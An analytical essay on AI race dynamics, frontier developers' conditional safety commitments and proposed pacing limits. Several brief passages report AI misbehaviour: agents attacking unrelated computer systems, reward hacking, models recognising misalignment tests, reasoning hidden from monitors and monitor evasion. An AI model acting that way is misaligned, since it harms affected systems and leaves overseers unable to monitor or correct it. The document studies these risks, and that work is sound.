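Better safety technology can make a race more dangerous, because it reduces the extra risk of going faster and so encourages teams to speed up. Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model slightly by adding a new technique that prevents a fifth of the disasters that would have occurred at any given safety level. The two hostile teams that knew nothing about capabilities would respond by lowering their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of disaster would then rise from 50 percent to 60 percent (0.8 × 0.75).

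A bigger advance would still help. If the technique prevented three-fifths of disasters, both teams would abandon all precautions, but the risk would fall to 40 percent. Modest improvements are dangerous if developers respond to them by speeding up.

This result may not hold when developers can wait and see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which waiting lets developers learn more about the risky technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily in the background. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, partly because a firm that has paused spends less time waiting for safety to catch up. But even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race if each firm expects the other to race.

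### Small groups and large ones

The number of parties to a voluntary agreement can affect whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or something closer to a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models the parties as AI researchers who may or may not follow an ethical norm. Each researcher who follows it gives up a share of what they have. If too few members of a group follow it, there is some chance that everyone in the group suffers a loss.

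Suppose following the norm takes 10 percent of a researcher's resources, and there is a 50 percent chance of losing everything if less than half the group follows it. One researcher's choice is decisive only if it brings the group up to half. Following the norm is therefore worthwhile when the chance of being decisive is above 20 percent (0.1/0.5).

In a group of four, a member is decisive if exactly one of the other three follows the norm. If only 5 percent of researchers follow it, the chance of that is about 14 percent, so the norm dies out. If 30 percent follow it, the chance is 44 percent and more researchers join. In a large population, adoption then settles at about 69 percent. Beyond that point, members can usually rely on others to follow the norm without following it themselves.

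In a group of 20, a member's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine of the other 19 follow the norm. The chance of this never exceeds about 18 percent, so a member is never better off following the norm. With the same cost and danger, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma.

LaCroix and Mohseni call the small-group case "bi-stable" because both universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors can last. As in a stag hunt, cooperation survives if members expect enough others to cooperate, but here some members keep free riding even in the better outcome.

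One study simulated 100 researchers who tend to copy whoever is doing better and sometimes switch strategies at random. Cooperation did better in smaller groups, when cooperating meant giving up less, and when researchers thought failure would be more likely or more harmful. But in some cases where a mix of cooperators and defectors could last, chance still kept nearly everyone defecting most of the time.

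They therefore recommend, among other things, starting with small voluntary groups and not bundling many demands into one agreement. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. That seems doubtful, since a developer that catches its critics exaggerating may ignore the next warning.

The advice suits researchers and laboratories better than it suits rival companies. There are only a few frontier developers, which should help them cooperate, but a company that delays a major model may give up far more than a researcher who follows a code of ethics. LaCroix and Mohseni describe such results as tentative hypotheses that need evidence.

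### Which races need rules?

Some races may need no rules. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who repeatedly choose between safe work and faster, cheaper, unsafe work. The first to finish wins a large prize, and they share it if they tie. An unsafe developer may lose everything to an accident. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

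Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, which in the model makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. If the risk of losing it is 20 percent, they can expect 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times what two safe developers would get, so the race leaves both better off. If the risk is above 33 percent, both would do better by working safely. Yet unsafe work keeps spreading until the risk reaches 78 percent, because a developer that works unsafely against a safe rival can take the whole prize instead of half. The developers therefore need outside restraint only when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent.

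This conclusion is based only on the developers' own losses. In the original version of the model, *To regulate or not* (2019), the unsafe player also bears the risk alone. If each accident also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the race with a 20 percent risk would produce 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, less than safe development. Unsafe work would then be worse for society even in a race where Han and colleagues would not intervene.

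They argue more convincingly that a regulator may not know the risk in time. A penalty on all unsafe work would slow harmless races along with dangerous ones. Their alternative lets the two developers agree beforehand to work safely and penalises only a developer that breaks the agreement. The penalty slows that developer down, and either the other developer or an outside institution can impose it.

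A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it can't exploit a careful rival either, because most developers willing to sign work unsafely when their rival refuses. In the simulations, developers that openly refused to sign prevailed at low risk. At moderate risk, developers that signed, worked safely and punished cheats were the most successful. Safe work also dominated at high risk.

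The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the developer imposing it. Cheats could survive when both lost the same amount of speed. The model also has only two developers, and each can tell when the other has cheated. The public, who might suffer from an accident, have no part in the agreement.

### An experiment with 338 people

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and competitive dynamics ranked among the five most severe. But these ratings don't show how people behave in a race.

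Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with volunteers recruited online. They paired the volunteers, and each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

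A winner could still lose all their earnings from the race to a "setback". The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair's assigned group.

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 players from the second round on. On average, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent group only after seeing the early results, so its higher figure is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be.

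The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. A simpler analysis showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for all these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as cause and effect.

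The rules also gave a large reward for a small amount of cheating. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a safe opponent would win outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points. Real developers may not be able to gain a decisive lead at so little risk.

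More importantly, every player had a rival, so without a group working alone, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. It also left out harm to others. The results do fit older contest experiments reviewed in the same paper, in which people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han describe direct evidence on technology races as limited.

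### If safety wins customers

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, each unit of safety slows a team down by the same amount. If safety also attracted customers, and they made up for half of the lost speed, the equilibrium safety level would double. The risk would fall from 50 percent to zero for the two hostile teams that knew nothing about capabilities, and from 80 percent to 60 percent for five such teams. If customers made up for all of the lost speed, no team would have a reason to skimp on safety.

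The race to the bottom therefore disappears for any safety measure that customers notice and value highly enough, like the chatbot training that Tsoy's travel agencies paid for, but not for measures that mainly protect people other than the customers.

Customers may learn that a product is unsafe only after it has caused harm. That knowledge can still discipline a company that sells to the same people for years, but it comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe.

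### If an accident would hurt every developer

Developers may race even when a disaster could ruin all of them, including the careful ones. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster leaves every team with nothing, and that the teams in their model still race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose launching a product first is worth 10 to a company and launching second is worth 2. There is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000, whether one company launches early or both do. If its rival will launch early anyway, a company can expect 10 − 100 = −90 from launching early too and 2 − 100 = −98 from waiting. It would launch early even if the disaster were ten times worse, because waiting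 would not reduce its expected loss from the disaster.

A small change to the example reverses the company's choice. If the second early launch raised the chance of disaster from 10 to 11 percent, the company's expected loss would rise by 10, more than the 8 it stood to gain, so it would wait. It would also wait if doing so led its rival to hold back. A shared disaster therefore fails to deter a company only when the company believes that its own choice makes no difference to the danger.

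In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint makes a difference because two firms face a risk of disaster only while the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits, so they race if the risk is low but keep to a safe pace out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be an equilibrium, much as in a stag hunt, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

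"Low" here means low for the firms. Suppose their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both would be better off racing as long as the risk of disaster from racing was constant and below 5 percent a year. A 4 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe that killed millions of people would not stop them, because in the model the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. So the objection has force, but the firms' self-interest protects the public only when the threat to the firms is large enough.

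### If leads are too small or too large

Racing makes little sense if the prize for being first is small. In the two-developer example, a developer that cut corners alone got a payoff of 12, compared with 10 if both took care. If late entrants could easily catch up and that payoff fell below 10, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Developers might still race, but only out of distrust. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* similarly finds that races in which a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory are generally at least as dangerous as others.

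Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may have no finish line. That weakens Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with a single winner, but the pressure to race remains, because companies may still hurry to stay ahead from year to year.

A very large lead can also end a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with full information, a leader whose advantage is at least *e* can choose complete safety. Fudenberg and Koh describe a similar outcome where the leader pauses while the follower catches up. The original conclusion is therefore strongest when the leading developers are close together and being first is worth a lot.

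A large lead is reassuring only if the leader's product is the sole source of danger. If any sufficiently capable model could help someone build a weapon, a careless developer in third place could cause a disaster no matter how cautious the leader is.

### If firms meet again and again

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but real companies release new models every few months and can react to what their rivals did last time. Repetition can make cooperation the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the original example, a developer that cuts corners gains 2 immediately. If its rival responds by cutting corners in every later round, the developer then gets 4 instead of 10 each time, a loss of 6 per round. When both developers start out careful and would retaliate like this, neither gains by cutting corners as long as there is at least a 25 percent chance after each round that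 another will follow.

That chance has to be higher if cheating takes time to discover. It has to be 50 percent if a developer can cut corners for two rounds before its rival finds out, and about 71 percent if it can do so for four. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about capabilities that firms develop internally and reveal only later. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Openness about capabilities therefore helps in their model, but it usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where nobody can respond.

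Retaliation also requires a clear violation. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, or may neglect safety without meaning to. Reciprocity can also spread carelessness as easily as care, and may have done so among the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

Repeated play makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, since two developers that each expect the other to cut corners can keep doing so indefinitely. Repetition helps least if AI advances so fast that one company could gain a decisive lead in a single step, because its rivals might then have no later round in which to retaliate.

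## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

Retaliation by rivals restrains a developer only if the developer expects it. A rival can create that expectation by announcing how its precautions will depend on what other companies do.

A conditional commitment depends on what competitors do, while an unconditional one holds regardless. Conditional commitments include matching commitments, which depend on a rival's conduct ("we will be careful as long as you are"), and threshold commitments, which depend on how many others do the same ("we will if enough others do").

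In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers each got 10 if both were careful and 4 if both cut corners. If only one cut corners, it got 12 and its careful rival got 0. The table shows the rival's payoffs when the first developer makes a promise and the rival believes it.

| First developer's promise | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and it cuts corners | 0 | 4 | Cut corners |
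| Unconditional: always careful | 10 | 12 | Cut corners |
| Matching: careful only if the rival is | 10 | 4 | Be careful |

The unconditional promise lets the rival collect 12 by cutting corners, which leaves the first developer worse off. The matching promise prevents this because the first developer would respond by cutting corners too. But it works only if the first developer can see what its rival is doing and react quickly.

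Threshold commitments suit larger groups. In the ten-firm example, adopting the safety standard lowered a firm's payoff by 6 and raised every firm's payoff, including its own, by 1. Suppose firms can sign a pledge that takes effect once seven have signed. If six have signed, the seventh gets 7 − 6 = 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. An eighth firm would get 2 by signing and 7 by staying out, so the remaining three firms free ride. If the pledge instead requires all ten signatures, the last firm gets 4 by signing and 0 by refusing. This prevents free riding but lets any one firm block the pledge. A firm that signs gives up nothing until the threshold is met, so signing a pledge that is unlikely to take effect is weak evidence of the firm's intentions.

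The effect of matching commitments depends on how careful developers are when they make them. Two careful developers can both stay careful if each promises to relax only if the other does. But if both start out careless and each promises to improve only after the other does, neither improves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply a stricter level. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the level its models' capabilities required.

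The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had one narrow exception that involved other developers. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's example was a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

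Version 2.0, released in October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its model would then add little to the danger. Before doing so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. But many people understood the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

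Anthropic also changed the policy in ways unrelated to this exception. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4. That month, version 2.2 of the policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

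Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models were available. Second, Anthropic found the political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

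Williams and Freund identify a collective action problem as the main justification for making safety commitments depend on what competitors do. The danger depends on what every developer does, so a company that stops alone falls behind and the danger remains.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own commitments include keeping its ASL-3 protections, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to copy it, from theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place.

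The most important change may be to the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will go further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer wrote a policy like the new one, each could wait for the others indefinitely. But Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. A single company that moved first could then lead Anthropic to strengthen its own safeguards.

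### What could still delay a model

No test result now automatically stops Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Under its policy, Anthropic would delay a model if its own safeguards were not ready and either competitors had adopted stronger safeguards or Anthropic had a clear lead. The company's leaders could also block a model. If Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its model would add little to the risk others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the risk report. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet its unconditional commitments.

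Anthropic issued three smaller revisions by the end of May 2026, and none restored the promise. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may choose to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with risk reports, published every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an automated method for finding ways around its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic, which both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

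### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

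These conditions are stricter in one respect than those in Anthropic's version 2.0. They depend on a rival's release, which is public, while Anthropic could act because a rival was "about to" pass a threshold, which outsiders can hardly check.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and notes that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserves its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A competitor's release could therefore affect how Meta classifies its own model, because a danger is no longer unique if another model already poses it.

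### The arithmetic of going second

Suppose a careless developer has released a powerful model without safeguards, creating a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, and each further model like it would add half a percentage point. If a second developer holds its own model back, the risk stays at 5 percent instead of rising to 5.5. But if releasing the model would keep that developer near the frontier, where it could cut the risk by a full point through research or by persuading governments, holding back would make the world less safe.

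Anthropic defended version 3.0 by arguing that if it stopped alone, it would lose the ability to do useful safety research while less responsible companies took the lead. In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company repeated this warning when it called for a way to pause the whole industry.

The same numbers also show how the argument can go wrong. If four developers release unprotected models, the risk is 6.5 percent. Each can truthfully claim that stopping alone would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, although it would fall to zero if all four stopped. The first developer to release an unprotected model can't use this argument, because its model raises the risk from zero to 5 percent.

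Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards when a rival was already creating the danger. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that under version 3.0, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold first unless others have committed not to. The clear-lead condition should partly prevent this, but Anthropic decides whether its lead is clear. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* cites Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so the condition may seldom apply.

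Exceptions can also build on each other. Suppose several companies' filters block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and one company cuts its filter to 80 percent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, a competitor might go down to 81 percent and still be more protective. If the first company later drops to 60, the competitor could move to 61. The clause stops a company from becoming the least careful in the industry, but still lets it weaken its safeguards almost as much as the least careful company does. Mowshowitz expects the behaviour of "the other guy" to become an almost universal excuse. He also thinks that endorsing the logic of a race makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

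Williams and Freund share some of these worries. They think other companies, which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might weaken them too without adding comparable transparency. They also think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises that would not put it at much of a competitive disadvantage, such as a minimum number of safety staff, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. They disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably, particularly because they thought the roadmap and risk reports would make Anthropic more transparent. They were less worried than others about the loss of the promise to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

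The best argument given for the change is about honesty. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Keeping the promise and relying on the exception would have given it a reason to argue that its model added little risk. A company that can report a high risk without having to stop has less reason to play it down. This argument holds even if falling behind would not have hurt safety research. But a pause would have been a much stronger warning than reporting an unacceptable risk and explaining why the company is going ahead.

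How much influence a company loses by falling behind also matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how safe practices can spread through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

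Dropping the promise did not end delays. Amodei wrote that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic was restricting access to the model because of its hacking abilities, which is a smaller step than halting development. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever gives up something important by pausing for an extended period.

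### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a pause in AI development that was close to a threshold commitment with a very high threshold. Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a pause would work only if major developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. It warned that training an AI model is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, describes the proposal as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

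In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable group, if equally misaligned, could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

His plan had three steps, and only the first was unconditional. In the first, Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it followed its own safety practices. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

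Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws before addressing safety.

Evaluators could make later conditional promises more effective. The matching promise in the table fails if a developer can't see what its rival is doing, and few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI company. Amodei expected companies to find it easier to set voluntary standards if permanent evaluators could verify compliance, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Giving evaluators access is also easier than slowing down, because a company loses some secrecy and staff time but not months of its lead. This may help explain why OpenAI agreed so quickly.

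Critics questioned who would control the process. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that such audits would remain voluntary and under company control until companies settled and published the details. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few powerful companies from one country deciding how fast the technology should advance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

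Evaluators have also had less access than the original offer suggested. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what the companies have done but reports that evaluators have not received the full access an employee would have, partly because the companies need to protect trade secrets.

### Fourteen days alone, 60 to 90 together

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to control the overall pace. He still opposed a general pause. He also announced steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for its competitors. It had postponed the start of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

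A smaller measure gives a rough idea of how much competition affects such decisions. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, although safety research may continue. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic supports a wait four to six times as long if its American competitors have to wait too.

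Outsiders can't easily verify either the postponement or the 14-day wait. The newsletter Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic knew the original training date, and that the company decides when its security work is good enough. Tech Trenches still accepts that some delay took place. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying training by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risks.

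In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. They said this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. The pause probably also served OpenAI's own interests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, relays TechCrunch's account linking the pause to a series of security incidents.

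### A limit measured in perplexity

Altman and Brockman proposed in a post that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They proposed this as a joint commitment and named no limit that OpenAI would observe alone.

Their preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it on 22 November. An AI language model learns during its first stage of training, called pretraining, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the tokens that actually come next in a text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its average loss is

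*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e*^*L*. A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. At one in two, the perplexity is 2. Better models have lower scores, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor under perplexity.

Pachocki wanted developers to stay above such a floor until they reached a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), one example he suggested was a successor to current methods of monitoring models' written reasoning. He did not specify exactly what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would check.

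A shared perplexity floor requires comparable scores, but companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its average loss is 2 and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the second splits it into 125, its average loss is 1.6 and its perplexity is about 5. A floor of 6 would stop only the second company, although neither model is better. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also vary with the training method and the data.

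InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't confirm them. Publishing them still had a downside for OpenAI, because they gave competitors a clearer idea of how far it had got.

### Which companies a limit would stop first

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing loss figures for successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought pretraining loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks well and can greatly increase its abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

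OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. The table uses Kaplan's figures as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

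A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. His reading supports Kaplan.

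A limit on pretraining would therefore be harder on companies that improve their models mainly through larger or better pretraining than on those that rely on reinforcement learning. It would also encourage the first group to use more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this could backfire, because badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise its reward instead of doing what its developers want. Among recent Claude models, those with more pretraining scored better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour. He cautioned that models increasingly recognise such tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

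Monitoring gives OpenAI a reason to focus on pretraining that capability scores don't address. OpenAI wants its models to stay easy to monitor, and has found that this gets harder as they grow more capable. Kaplan concedes that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it. A limit on perplexity might therefore keep models easy to monitor for longer, even if it limited their overall ability poorly.

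A limit on computing power would also affect companies unequally. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, so a ceiling at that level would not have restricted those models but would have stopped any rival that used more computing power to reach the same ability. He would rather combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before companies use new models internally. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and a short wait, so parts of this package would be easier for it to adopt than for a company starting from nothing.

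The form of the limit also affects whether the leader keeps its lead. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another and both accept a fixed capability ceiling for six months. The leader reaches the ceiling and stops, and the follower catches up four months later. If both must instead wait 75 days before using each new model to build the next, the leader keeps roughly the same lead. All else equal, a leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, such as this waiting period, and a follower should prefer a fixed ceiling. A very high ceiling would not restrict a company well behind the frontier for some time, but it would stop the leaders from getting further ahead.

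## Adopting a standard without following it

A company that promises to protect its models' weights from theft has joined a standard. If it then publishes a security policy, it has documented its plans. It complies only if it does what the policy requires, such as removing access from employees who don't need it. These precautions reduce harm only if they stop a thief who would otherwise have succeeded. A company can sign the standard without writing a policy, publish a policy that its engineers ignore, or follow its policy exactly and still lose the weights because the policy guarded against the wrong kind of thief.

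Each stage is harder for outsiders to observe than the one before. Anyone can read a list of signatories or a published policy, but outsiders need the company's permission to find out who can access the model weights, and nobody can count the thefts that were prevented. Most studies of AI companies' promises therefore measure whether companies joined a standard or documented a policy, and readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about whether companies follow it.

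### Who joins when nobody checks

Suppose an industry has three firms: a clean one that emits 10 tonnes of pollution a year, a middling one that emits 20 and a dirty one that emits 40. An association offers a green label, for a fee of 2, to any firm that promises to emit no more than 15 tonnes a year. The clean firm already meets this limit, while meeting it would cost the middling firm 2 and the dirty firm 8. The label is worth 5 to the middling and dirty firms, but only 1 to the clean firm, which already has a good name.

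If nobody checks compliance, the middling and dirty firms both join, ignore the limit and each gain 5 − 2 = 3. The clean firm would lose 1 by joining, so it stays out. Only the two worst polluters then carry the label, and no firm has reduced its pollution.

If an auditor catches a cheat 35 percent of the time, and the cheat then loses the label and pays a penalty of 5, cheating brings an average loss of 0.5. The middling firm does better by cutting its emissions to 15, which leaves it with 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. The dirty firm stays out, because complying would cost it more than the label is worth. Once the label reliably identifies cleaner firms, it may be worth more than 2 to the clean firm, which would then join as well.

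The members now emit 12.5 tonnes on average and the outsider 40, a gap of 27.5 tonnes, but the scheme removed only 5. Most of the gap comes from selection, meaning the firms that joined already differed from those that didn't. Without the auditor, selection works in the opposite direction and makes a useless scheme look harmful. A good study therefore compares how members and non-members change over time and adjusts for whatever led some of them to join. It can adjust only for factors that were measured, so a new manager who would have cut pollution anyway, and who also likes certificates, will make the certificate look effective.

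### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Member companies had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But in its early years the programme did not require outside checks on their progress and had no explicit penalties for falling short.

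In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied the results at 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants report their emissions of listed chemicals. They adjusted for each chemical's toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

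Firms with higher emissions for their size and industry were more likely to belong to the programme, as were larger and better-known firms. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly.

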